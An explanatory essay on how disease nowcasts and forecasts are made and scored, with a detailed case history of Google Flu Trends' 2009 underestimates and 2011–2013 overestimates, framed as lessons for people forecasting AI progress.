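# Why data-driven disease nowcasting failed, and what that implies for forecasting AI

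## How nowcasts and forecasts are made and scored

Disease nowcasting estimates how much illness there is now, before the official count is complete. Disease forecasting estimates how much there will be in the coming days or weeks. Health agencies use both to plan hospital staffing and warn the public, and since the late 2000s researchers and technology companies have tried to improve them with large data sets. Some of the best-known attempts went badly. Google Flu Trends, which began estimating US flu activity from web searches in 2008, produced estimates that were too high for long periods before Google closed it in 2015. Several widely quoted projections of COVID-19 deaths in spring 2020 were also far off. Forecast hubs, public projects that collect many teams' forecasts before the outcome is known and score them all the same way, did better, but they also did poorly when an epidemic changed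 direction.

Forecasters of AI now do something similar when they fit curves to a fairly short record and extend them. It is hard to discuss which of the epidemiologists' mistakes they risk repeating without knowing how disease figures are produced and how to tell a good forecast from a lucky one.

### Why the latest figures are usually too low

A case of flu or dengue fever reaches national statistics in stages. *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022) describes the usual route, in which laboratories and clinics report to a local health department, which reports to the state, which reports to the national agency, with a delay at each step. Some events, such as deaths, are inherently delayed and may enter the records weeks or months after the infection that caused them, according to *Behind the Model*, from the US Centers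 for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Agencies publish the data they have and add the rest later, which epidemiologists call backfill.

First reports vary widely in how complete they are. Beesley and colleagues reconstructed weekly reports for dengue in Puerto Rico from 1990 to 2009 and found that the first report included only about 5% of the cases eventually reported. For influenza-like illness in the United States between 2010 and 2019, the first report included roughly 70–90%.

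Much of flu forecasting relies on influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, about 4,000 outpatient providers report their total visits and their ILI visits each week, and the CDC publishes the percentage that were for ILI. The count doesn't depend on a lab test, so it also includes other viruses with the same symptoms. Until the 2021–22 season, the definition excluded illness with a known cause other than influenza. Dropping that exclusion was an instrument change, a change in how people measure a quantity that shifts the figure even if the quantity stays the same.

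Late reports can make an epidemic look as if it has just begun to fade, even when it hasn't. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill in each of three successive weeks, and all the reports are in for the first week, 90% for the second and 60% for the third. The weekly counts would then be 1,000, 900 and 600.

A nowcast corrects for reporting delays. If 600 cases have been reported so far for the latest week, and older weeks with complete counts usually had 60% of their cases by this point, the estimate is 600 ÷ 0.60 = 1,000. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) arrange the records in a triangle, with a row for each week of illness and a column for each length of delay. The old rows are full, and the newest has only its first cell. They fill the empty cells using the pattern in the full rows. They then make nowcasts for past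 dates in the same way, compare them with the final counts, and use the size of the errors to put a range around the new estimate.

The calculation is accurate only if the reporting delay has not changed. If a holiday slows reporting and only 50% of cases are in, the 600 reports represent 1,200 cases, but the calculation still gives 1,000. For dengue, where the share reported is 5%, a drop of one percentage point makes the true number 25% higher than the estimate. According to CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Video 4* (2026), nowcasting is hardest early in an outbreak, when the reporting system is still settling down. Revisions can also lower counts. Beesley and colleagues found that Vermont's ILI counts for 2017–18 often fell after the first report.

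Another way to nowcast is to use a signal that arrives sooner than the official figure and tends to move with it, such as the number of people searching the web for flu symptoms. This requires a stable link between searching and being ill, and in the well-known case of Google Flu Trends, that link changed.

### Nowcast, forecast and scenario projection

A nowcast estimates what is happening now. The CDC, for example, estimates how many recent emergency department visits for COVID-19, flu and RSV (a common respiratory virus) will be counted once all the reports are in.

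A forecast concerns a future date, and a good one comes with probabilities. As of 11 November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) predicted between 8,300 and 34,400 flu admissions in the week ending 28 November. Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a web page that charts the CDC's hospital data, puts the reported number at 17,955. That is within the forecast range, but the top of the range was about four times the bottom, and the reported number may still change.

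A scenario projection estimates what would happen if stated assumptions held, without predicting whether they will. In August 2025 the CDC modelled the coming COVID-19 winter twice, once assuming that a new variant with a moderate ability to evade immunity would emerge and once assuming that none would.

Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, describe forecasts as unconditional predictions and scenario projections as conditional ones. A forecaster has to account for every uncertainty, including what governments and the public will do, in a single set of probabilities. A scenario modeller may make fixed assumptions about some of these uncertainties without stating how likely those assumptions are. If the scenarios together span the important possibilities and someone assigns each a probability, the weighted combination of their projections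 is a forecast. Without those probabilities, a reader who ignores a projection's assumptions is treating it as a forecast that its makers never made.

Scenario projections are also hard to score because their assumptions are unlikely ever to hold completely, as Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025) note in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*. When a projection misses, the modeller can always say that conditions differed from those assumed, and will sometimes be right. The CDC did check its COVID-19 scenarios, and its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that they gave a useful estimate of the peak's timing, within about a week, but overestimated its height.

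### Baselines, overfitting and coverage

An error of 10% is poor if a much simpler method would have achieved 5%. Forecasters therefore compare a model with a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast that the model must beat to be useful. The usual baseline in epidemiology is that next week will equal this week, with some allowance for noise. It is harder to beat than it looks. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that the baseline in its flu forecasting challenge outscored nine of the 28 models that took part for most of the season.

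A model can lose to a baseline by overfitting, which means matching chance features of past data so that it fits the past well but predicts badly. Take four weekly counts, 100, 110, 105 and 120. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers and passes exactly through all four points. A straight line has two, and misses some of the points by several cases. For the fifth week the line gives about 122, the baseline gives 120, and the cubic gives 190. For the sixth week the cubic gives 350. The cubic fits perfectly because it treats the third week's dip as part of the epidemic's pattern, though the dip may only reflect a quiet Monday at a few clinics. More data do not automatically prevent overfitting. A researcher who can choose among millions of candidate signals to match a few hundred weeks of illness will find some that match by chance.

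*Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, states that only data not used to fit a model can show how accurate it is. The usual practice is to fit on one stretch of the record and test on another, but this rule is easy to break. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation*, a chapter on time series, repeats the statistician Chris Chatfield's list of ways to make a forecast look more accurate than it is. One is to fit several models, pick the one that does best on the test data, and report its result on those same data as if they had played no part in the choice. Another is to use later values of a helpful variable that nobody could have had at the time. Testing a model on revised disease data causes a similar problem, because the final counts include better information about recent weeks than the model would have had in real use. The surest protection is to publish the forecast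 before the outcome is known.

Forecasts that give ranges can also be checked for coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. A forecaster's 95% intervals should contain about 95 outcomes in 100. If they contain only 70, the forecaster was overconfident. Measuring coverage takes many forecasts, so the single hit on 28 November 2026 is very weak evidence about whether the CDC's ranges are the right width. Forecasters can also raise their coverage by giving vaguer ranges, since a range from zero to the whole population always contains the outcome.

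### The weighted interval score

Forecasters want a single number that rises both when a range is uselessly wide and when the outcome falls outside it. The weighted interval score (WIS) does this. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, describes it as the de facto standard among epidemic forecasters. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) set it out for the COVID-19 forecasts that teams were then submitting as a median and a set of intervals.

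It starts from the score of one interval. Let the interval run from *l* to *u*, let *y* be the outcome, and let α be the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% one. Then

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term is the width. The other two are penalties for an outcome below or above the interval, in proportion to the distance. The WIS combines the scores of *K* intervals with the error of the median *m*:

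$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the data. With no intervals, the formula reduces to the distance between the predicted median and the outcome.

Suppose three forecasters each give a median of 100 and one 50% interval, and the outcome is 150. With α = 0.5, the penalty is four points for every case by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

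| 50% interval | Width | Distance missed | Interval score | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 40 | 30 | 40 + 4 × 30 = 160 | (25 + 40) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 43 |
| 95 to 105 | 10 | 45 | 10 + 4 × 45 = 190 | (25 + 47.5) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 48 |
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 0 | 100 | (25 + 25) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33 |

The overconfident forecaster, with the range of 95 to 105, scores worst. Her penalty for width is 30 points lower than that for the range of 80 to 120, but her range lies 15 cases further from the outcome, which adds 60 points. Had the outcome been 100, the order would have reversed, with scores of about 2 for the narrow range, 7 for the middle one and 17 for the widest. A narrow range improves the score when the forecaster has grounds for confidence, and an average over many outcomes shows whether she had them.

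The factor of 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report the interval they believe. Raising the upper end of a 50% interval by one case always adds one point of width, and it removes four points of penalty if the outcome lies above the interval. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than one in four. Her best strategy is to put the upper end where she believes a quarter of the probability lies above it, and the lower end where she believes a quarter lies below it, which is an honest 50% interval. Statisticians call a score proper when honest reporting is the best strategy.

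Other proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare a loose forecast centred on 60 cases with a tighter one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score slightly favours the loose forecast, which gave a little more probability to 190. The WIS favours the tighter one, 88 against 104 (lower is better), because its predictions were closer to the outcome. For a hospital counting beds, closeness seems more useful. But Bracher and colleagues allow that the harsher logarithmic score may suit better if a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

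To compare a model with the baseline, the CDC divides the model's WIS by the baseline's. A ratio below 1 means the model did better.

### When the forecast or the data change the outcome

None of these checks guards against feedback, meaning any way that a measurement, a forecast or the quantity being forecast changes what happens next. Feedback has taken three forms in the history of disease forecasting.

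- The measuring service changes the data, as when a search engine begins to suggest flu-related queries and then records more of them.
- People react to the forecast: during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to another article in CDC's *Behind the Model* series, case forecasts helped to guide the timing and intensity of public health restrictions, which in turn affect the number of cases.
- The quantity alters its own growth, as infections do when they leave people immune; the CDC thinks that the large COVID-19 wave of summer 2025 may be one reason why the following winter's was small.

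The second form is hard to score. If a city closes its schools because of a forecast surge and the surge never comes, the forecast scores badly, and we can't tell from the score whether the forecast was wrong or helped prevent the surge.

Forecasts about AI concern several different quantities. Many predict scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to test AI systems. These scores cannot exceed 100%, and they stop being informative once the tasks are too easy to tell the best systems apart. Other forecasts predict task length, the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks that a system can complete with a given reliability. Companies and investors forecast revenue, which of these quantities is most like hospital admissions because it is published regularly, in natural units, and with a delay. Many people also forecast the dates of milestones, such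 as the first system able to do some whole class of work as well as a professional. A milestone happens at most once, so a forecaster may wait years for a single outcome to score, and people may then disagree about whether it has occurred.

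## Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2009: matching millions of searches to a few flu seasons

Google announced Flu Trends, a public website that used counts of Google searches to estimate the level of influenza-like illness in the United States every day, on 11 November 2008. The CDC published its own figures with a lag of one to two weeks. In *How we help track flu trends* (2008), a blog post from the day after the launch, Google's policy lawyer Pablo Chavez hoped that health workers and the public would use the estimates to prepare better for flu season.

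A two-week delay in flu figures can be long compared with the time a season takes to peak. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, dated the start of each season from the week when ILI first rose clearly above its usual level. Nationally, the 2007–08 season peaked seven weeks after it started, and the 2008–09 season peaked after only two. An official with two-week-old figures in early 2009 would have learned of the season's start at about the time it peaked. Copeland, Romano and colleagues, in *Google Disease Trends*, a 2013 update from the company, list vaccine stocks and public health messages among the decisions officials base on expected flu levels.

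The CDC planned to use the site as a prompt for further checks. Lyn Finelli, the agency's head of flu surveillance, said her staff would look at it daily or several times a week, ask Google about anything unusual and warn state and local health departments (CIDRAP News, *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity*, 2008).

### How the model chose its searches

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009), published in *Nature*, set out the method. Five of its six authors worked at Google and the sixth at the CDC. They started with hundreds of billions of searches from 2003 to 2008 and kept the 50 million most common queries, on any subject. They treated each exact wording as a separate query, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were counted separately. For each query, they divided the number of searches in a place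 each week by the total number of searches there that week. Otherwise, most queries would have seemed to grow because Google was gaining users.

They then scored every query against the CDC's ILI percentages for nine regions of the country. Each region had 128 weeks of data from four flu seasons, between September 2003 and March 2007. For each query in each region, they fitted an equation to 96 of the weeks, used it to estimate the other 32, and calculated the correlation between those estimates and the CDC's figures. (A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means no such relation.) They did this four times, using each week once as a test, which gave four correlations per region and 36 per query. The query's score was the average of the 36, after a transformation that spreads out values close to 1. Testing 50 million queries in nine regions meant fitting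 450 million models.

To decide how many of the top-scoring queries to use, the team added up the searches for the best query, the best two, the best three and so on, and checked how well each total estimated flu in the held-out weeks. The estimates were most accurate with 45 queries and got much worse after the team added the 81st, "oscar nominations".

The final model used the combined share of searches that went to those 45 queries. If *Q* is that share and *P* is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, the equation is

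$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} + \varepsilon$$

The fraction *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds that a visit is for ILI, and ε is the error. When both shares are small, the odds nearly equal the shares, so with β₁ equal to 1, doubling the share of flu searches would roughly double the estimated share of flu visits. The 45 queries had no separate weights, so the most popular ones had the most influence. The team fitted one β₁ for the whole country, using 9 × 128 = 1,152 data points.

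The model fit those points well, with an average correlation of 0.90 across the regions. The team had kept back 42 later weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008. On these, the average correlation was 0.97, and the lowest in any region was 0.92. On 3 March 2008, the estimates showed that flu in the mid-Atlantic states had peaked in the eighth week of the year, which the CDC's figures later confirmed.

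This was a more careful test than many models get, but the season held back for testing was not entirely new to the developers, because they had run preliminary versions throughout that winter and shared the results with the CDC every week. According to CIDRAP News, the draft paper that Google posted at launch also had a different design, with 53 queries and nine regional models.

Google did not publish the list of queries. Finelli explained that people might change how they searched if they knew which terms the model used. Copeland and colleagues recall that when the *New York Times* covered the launch, it mentioned a query that was in the model, and searches for it went up immediately.

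### Fifty million candidates for 1,152 data points

Fitting two numbers to 1,152 data points left little room for overfitting. The risk came earlier, when the team picked 45 queries out of 50 million. Testing on held-out weeks gave limited protection because the team scored every candidate on those same weeks.

It is possible to estimate how well the luckiest candidate would do. Take a series that has nothing to do with flu and compare it with *n* independent data points. The chance that its correlation with them is *r* or stronger is very roughly (1 − *r*²)^(*n*/2). Among *N* such series, the expected number that do this well is *N* times that chance. Setting this number equal to one gives the best match that luck should produce:

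$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{1 - N^{-2/n}}$$

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proved a more exact version that replaces *n* with *n* − 2. For *N* = 50 million candidates, ln *N* is about 17.7, which gives these results.

| Independent data points | Calculation | Best correlation expected by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | √(1 − e^(−35.5/1,152)) | 0.17 |
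| 128 | √(1 − e^(−35.5/128)) | 0.49 |
| 30 | √(1 − e^(−35.5/30)) | 0.83 |

The 1,152 data points were far from independent. Flu spreads through the whole country in the same few months, so nine regions in one week give much less information than nine separate weeks would. If the regions were exact copies of each other, the 1,152 points would hold only as much information as 128. With 1,152 independent points, chance matches would not have been a problem, because the best of 50 million unrelated queries would have reached a correlation of only 0.17.

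Neighbouring weeks are also alike, so 128 weeks of data hold fewer than 128 independent points. Doornik (2010), in *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data*, found that weekly ILI behaves almost like a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. By the arithmetic in *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022), a statistical study of climate data, if two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own previous values, the correlation between them varies by chance as much as it would with about a tenth as many independent points. The 128 weeks would then be worth about 13 independent ones. That is probably too low for Flu Trends, because many search series jump around more from week to week. Nobody has measured the right number, and 30 is only a plausible guess, but with 30 independent weeks, luck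 alone could produce a correlation of 0.83.

The statistician Yule gave a famous example of this in 1926, which *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) revisits. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages in England and Wales held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate. Both fell slowly, and neither caused the other.

The formula probably overstates the danger. The team averaged each query's score over nine regions, and a query that matches by luck in one region is less likely to match in the other eight, to the extent that the regions differ. The method also used no information about what a query meant, yet all 45 top-scoring queries were about flu, its symptoms, its treatment or related illnesses. If they had matched only by luck, most would have been about something else.

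### Flu or winter

Of the 55 queries just below the cut, 19 were on topics unrelated to flu, such as high school basketball, and these 19 accounted for more than half of the searches for all 55.

Critics later wrote that Google's developers had removed such terms by hand, an account that comes from the political scientist David Lazer in Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*. But Ginsberg and colleagues write that they deliberately did not filter queries by subject, partly because nonsense at the top of the ranking would have shown that their approach did not work. Basketball dropped out because the model fit best with the top 45 queries, and basketball ranked lower. Judgement played a larger part in the 2009 revision, according to *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* (Santillana, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), which criticises Google for excluding some queries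 on the basis of opinion.

Basketball searches, however, matched flu because of the season, not by luck. Americans play and follow basketball in winter, when flu is also common, so the match would last as long as flu came in winter. When Santillana and colleagues used a public Google tool to list the 100 queries most closely correlated with ILI between 2003 and March 2009, the list included "flu symptoms" and "bronchitis", but also "harlem globetrotters", "virginia wrestling", "spring break dates" and "st louis cardinals spring training". More than two dozen of the 100 were, like the last four, unrelated to flu.

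Cutting the list at 45 removed the obvious cases, but a query about illness can still follow the season more closely than the flu. People get bronchitis and pneumonia from many infections, and search for them more in cold months. Such queries made up a large part of the model, which is why critics called the first version part flu detector, part winter detector. As long as every flu epidemic in the data happened in winter, nobody could tell the two parts apart.

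### The spring wave of 2009

In April 2009 a new strain of influenza, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States. It caused the first flu pandemic in more than forty years, beginning just as the normal season was ending. Flu Trends barely detected it. Olson and colleagues found that national ILI peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits that spring, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.5%. Google's estimate of the total illness above the normal level for the time of year was about 3% of the CDC's figure. In New York City, which had a severe outbreak, ILI reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

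*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by three researchers from Google and one from the CDC, found that the correlation between the original model's estimates and the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 between late March and early August 2009. From March to December, the model's estimates were too low by 1.4 percentage points on average, more than five times its average error in the six earlier seasons. It would also have done badly in the autumn, when most infections happened. By Santillana and colleagues' figures, it put the autumn peak at 4.3% of visits, while the CDC reported 7.7%.

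Cook and colleagues excluded the weeks of 27 April and 3 May from their scoring because of the enormous press coverage at the time. Olson and colleagues included those weeks, started scoring four weeks later than Cook and colleagues did, and got a very high *R*² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91 for the same wave. Both teams agree that the estimates were far too low. The difference in correlation probably comes from the choice of weeks, since a single sharp spike shared by both series can greatly raise the correlation.

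The model's estimates were too low because people made fewer of the searches it used than expected from the level of illness. This was surprising because Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in the *Nature* paper that worried but healthy people might search for flu during a pandemic and push the estimates too high. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's figures, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well short of them. Searches for "swine flu" were common, but the model did not include them because the term had no history of rising and falling with ILI.

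Cook and colleagues suggest several reasons without claiming to know which mattered most. People searched less for complications, which made up much of the model's search volume. They may also use different words for flu in summer than in winter. There is also some evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. If so, part of the gap came from a change in who the CDC's data counted, though this could hardly explain a gap as large as New York's.

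Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. The developers kept the same basic method but added ILI data from 29 March to 13 September 2009 and allowed less common queries. The number of queries rose from about 40, by Cook and colleagues' count, to about 160, and only 11 were in both versions.

| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Searches about complications and their symptoms | 48% | 17% |
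| Searches about flu symptoms | 8% | 69% |
| Correlation with CDC data, March to August 2009 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Correlation with CDC data, August to December 2009 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Typical error, August to December 2009 | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |

The developers had fitted the revised model to the weeks of the spring wave, so the 0.95 doesn't show that the model could have detected that wave. The autumn figures are a better test because most of those weeks came after the fitting data ended. The revised model's national estimates peaked at 7.1%, close to the CDC's 7.7%, but Olson and colleagues found that its estimates for New York City peaked three weeks too early.

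Cook and colleagues concluded that both versions had performed well before and during the pandemic. Olson and colleagues disagreed, and their argument seems stronger. An early-warning system is most useful when something unusual happens, and the original model's estimates showed nothing unusual in spring 2009, during the pandemic.

Search data contained useful information about the pandemic. Santillana and colleagues built an alternative model that gave each of their 100 queries its own weight and refitted the weights every week as new CDC figures arrived. It estimated the autumn peak at 8.0%. They designed it in 2013, knowing how Flu Trends had failed, but fitted it only to data that would have been available at the time of each estimate. It gave little or no weight to most of the sports and travel queries, without anyone having to remove them.

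### What one more winter could test

The validation season showed some weaknesses, but the team didn't measure them. Correlation measures whether two series move together, regardless of their levels, so an estimate that is always half the true value has a correlation of 1 with it. Doornik calculated a national correlation of 0.98 for the validation weeks, but also found long stretches of systematic error across the whole record, with most winter peaks underestimated.

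Ginsberg and colleagues also did not report a comparison with a baseline. Doornik built one from past ILI figures alone, forecasting two weeks ahead to allow for the CDC's delay. Over the 2007–08 season its typical error was 0.54 percentage points, against 0.58 for Flu Trends. A second baseline, which also used holidays and the time of year, had an error of 0.36. These comparisons slightly favour the baselines, because Doornik used the CDC's later, corrected data, but they suggest that searches on their own added less than a correlation of 0.97 implies. Doornik got better results by averaging search-based estimates with those from the second baseline.

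No test on the data available in 2008 could have shown how the model would handle a pandemic. The 42 validation weeks in nine regions gave 378 data points, but all of them came from one winter of ordinary seasonal flu. Google's search records went back only to 2003. The CDC gave the team no ILI figures for the months outside the flu season, so the developers left those months out of the fitting and called the site's summer estimates "unvalidated". Much of the pandemic's spring wave fell in those months. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that before 2009 no one could test whether people would search for pandemic flu as they did for seasonal flu.

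The revised model's developers had seen one pandemic, but they still had not seen a winter in which months of news coverage led healthy people to search for flu, and from 2011 the model's estimates ran too high.

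## Google Flu Trends, 2010 to 2015: changing searches, persistent overestimates and closure

Flu came early to the United States in the winter of 2012–13, and Google's estimates rose far above the official figures. For the week starting 13 January 2013, Flu Trends estimated that influenza-like illness accounted for 10.56% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 4.52% (Copeland et al., 2013). Google was still using the model it had introduced in September 2009, after the original version missed the spring wave of swine flu.

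*Nature* drew attention to the overestimates in February 2013, and most press coverage blamed an unusual season. In March 2014 the political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues showed in *Science* that the problem was older. Flu Trends had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. The errors of 2011–12 had attracted little notice because there wasn't much flu that winter. In the first week of 2012, Google estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%, a difference of only about one percentage point, but the estimate was nearly two-thirds too high.

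The errors also followed a pattern. An estimate that was too high one week was usually too high by a similar amount the next, and the error varied with the time of year. Anyone who knew the recent errors could therefore have predicted part of the next one and subtracted it, but Google's model made no such correction. *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), a blog post by an engineer on the project, explains that the model used CDC data only in its initial training, not during the season.

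### Old CDC figures against new searches

In *Predicting consumer behavior with Web search*, Goel, Hofman and colleagues (2010), researchers at Yahoo, mostly tested whether searches could forecast film takings, video game sales and song rankings, and found that they could. They also found that Flu Trends was not much more accurate than a simple projection from CDC figures that were usually two weeks old. *What Can Search Predict?*, a post on the blog Messy Matters, uses Cold Bay, Alaska, to show why such baselines matter. The town has only ten sunny days a year, so predicting cloud every day would be right 97% of the time.

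Lazer's team repeated the comparison on later data with two models of their own. One ignored searches and estimated this week's ILI from older CDC figures and the week of the year. The other added Google's estimate and its recent errors. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, their follow-up on the 2013–14 season, give the formula for the combined model:

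$$F_t = \alpha + \beta_1 G_t + \beta_2 F_{t-2} + \beta_3 (G_{t-2}-F_{t-2}) + \beta_4 (G_{t-3}-F_{t-3}) + s_t$$

Here *F* is the CDC's figure, *G* is Google's estimate, *t* is the current week and *s* is an adjustment for the time of year. The two terms in brackets are Google's errors two and three weeks ago, the latest that could be known. Suppose Google estimated 4% two weeks ago, the CDC has now reported 2.5% for that week, and Google estimates 5% today. If the whole 1.5-point error has persisted, the corrected estimate is 3.5%. The fitted weights determine how much of the error to carry forward.

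In the *Science* comparison, Google's estimates had a mean absolute error (the average size of the miss) of 0.486 percentage points, while a model that used only CDC data had an error of 0.311. Even CDC data that were three weeks old gave better estimates than Flu Trends. Adding Google's estimates and their errors to the CDC data still improved the model, cutting its error by a quarter to 0.232.

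### Did news coverage cause the overestimates?

Google's explanation was that worried people who were not ill searched for flu because it was in the news. Copeland and colleagues had known since 2008 that surges in searching after a news story usually last three to seven days, and the system had "spike detectors" to remove them. In 2012–13 searches stayed high for the whole season, which the detectors could not handle. When it announced the 2013 revision, Google said there had been more flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before (quoted in eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*).

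The timing supports this account. Copeland and colleagues published figures for five weeks around the peak, including the estimates the same model would have produced if they had refitted it to data from 2003 to 2012.

| Week starting | CDC | Flu Trends as published | Same model, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% |
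| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% |

The CDC's figure fell after the week of 23 December, while Google's kept rising for three more weeks. New York State declared a public health emergency over flu in January, after national ILI had peaked. Searches by people reading about the emergency would have produced a rise like Google's, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows which searches came from people who were ill.

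Lazer and colleagues doubted that news was the main cause. Google presented its chart of news volume against error as starting in 2004, but the news data appeared to begin only in 2010. The chart therefore left out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when coverage was also heavy and the 2009 model's estimates were fairly accurate. The bird flu example is weak evidence because the developers had fitted the model to data from that winter, so a good match was expected. Autumn 2009 is stronger evidence because most of that season came after the fitting data ended. News also can't easily explain why the estimates were so far off in 2011–12, when flu was mild.

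Over the five weeks, the published estimates exceeded the CDC's figures by a total of 22.8 points, and the refitted estimates exceeded them by 12.0. Nearly half of the excess therefore seems to have arisen because the link between searches and illness had shifted before the season, and Google had not re-estimated it since 2009. The rest appeared during the season, most likely because of news coverage. This division is rough because it rests on only five weeks, which Google chose.

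### Did Google change its own instrument?

The critics thought that Google's changes to its search service were a more likely cause. Flu Trends relied on the share of searches that went to certain queries. If the results page starts suggesting a flu query to people who would not have typed it, that share rises even though illness has not changed. This would be both an instrument change and a form of feedback, because the service would be altering the data it measures.

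Google's own announcements show that it changed its search service. In June 2011, it announced improvements to the lists of related searches that it showed to users, though its examples were about films and Greek philosophers, not illness (Google, 2011). In February 2012, it began to answer searches for symptoms with a list of possible conditions, which people could use to refine their search (*Improving health searches, because your health matters*, 2012). Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) then listed 86 changes for June and July of that year, a normal rate given that *The evolution of search in six minutes* (2011) mentions roughly 500 improvements in a typical year. The list shows that the service kept changing, but it doesn't show that any of the 86 changes affected flu searches.

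The evidence that these changes caused the overestimates is indirect. Lazer's team used Google Correlate, a public tool that found the searches most closely matching a given data series. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, closely followed Flu Trends' errors. The new suggestions might have encouraged these searches, but worried news readers would probably have made them too. Looking through a huge number of queries for a match is also the method that had misled Google.

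The timing only partly supports the idea that Google's search suggestions caused the overestimates. The change to related searches came two months before the long run of overestimates began, so it could have contributed. The change to symptom searches came in February 2012, but the estimates were already nearly two-thirds too high in the first week of January. Only Google could have tested the idea directly, by comparing people who saw the suggestions with people who did not.

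Neither explanation accounts for all the errors. Changes to the service would better explain why they lasted two years, while news would better explain the extra surge in January 2013. A gradual change in how people search, with no action by Google, would also fit the two years of errors.

Lazer's team used "blue team" for changes of this kind, which the provider makes for its own business reasons, such as making searches quicker or earning more from advertising. They used "red team" for users' attempts to manipulate the data. For example, political campaigns and companies have tried to make a candidate or product trend on Twitter because they know journalists watch the trends. The team saw no sign of manipulation in Flu Trends, but expected it to become more tempting as more people relied on such data.

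Deliberate manipulation and changes by the provider need different defences. Keeping the list of queries secret makes manipulation harder. But it does not protect against the provider's changes, which happen whether or not anyone is monitoring flu, and it makes those changes much harder for outsiders to detect.

### A model that outsiders could not repair

Google never published the 45 queries in the original model or the roughly 160 in its successor, because it feared publicity would change how people searched. Lazer's team accepted that for privacy reasons Google could not release individual search records, but saw no such obstacle to releasing weekly totals.

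Attempts to reconstruct the model from public information failed. Google Correlate included a link meant to show how Google had built Flu Trends, but the results included none of the example queries from Google's papers. The tool also had only national data, while Google had chosen its queries using data from nine regions.

Google's published estimates were also confusing. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years contained the original 2008 model's estimates. They could confirm this only with an old copy of the website from the Internet Archive. For 6 October 2013, two Google files supposedly from the same model contained estimates of 1.405% and 0.328%, while the CDC's figure was about 1.27%. The researchers tried to ask Google about the difference but got no answer.

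Outsiders could still measure Flu Trends' errors and correct its output, as the combined model did, but they could not identify and remove the queries causing the errors.

### Revision and closure

After the 2012–13 season, Copeland and colleagues reduced the influence of some flu queries when an independent measure showed heavy news coverage of flu. They also replaced the single total of searches with Elastic Net, a method that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights of unhelpful queries, often to zero. In the week of 13 January 2013, this would have given an estimate of 5.82%, still too high but much closer to 4.52%.

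It is unclear how much of this went into the service. Stefansen, one of Copeland's co-authors, wrote in 2014 that the 2013–14 model was a retrained version "still using the original method". He also wrote that Google had retrained its model once a year, but according to the 2013 paper, Google had not retrained it, because the 2009 model had performed well.

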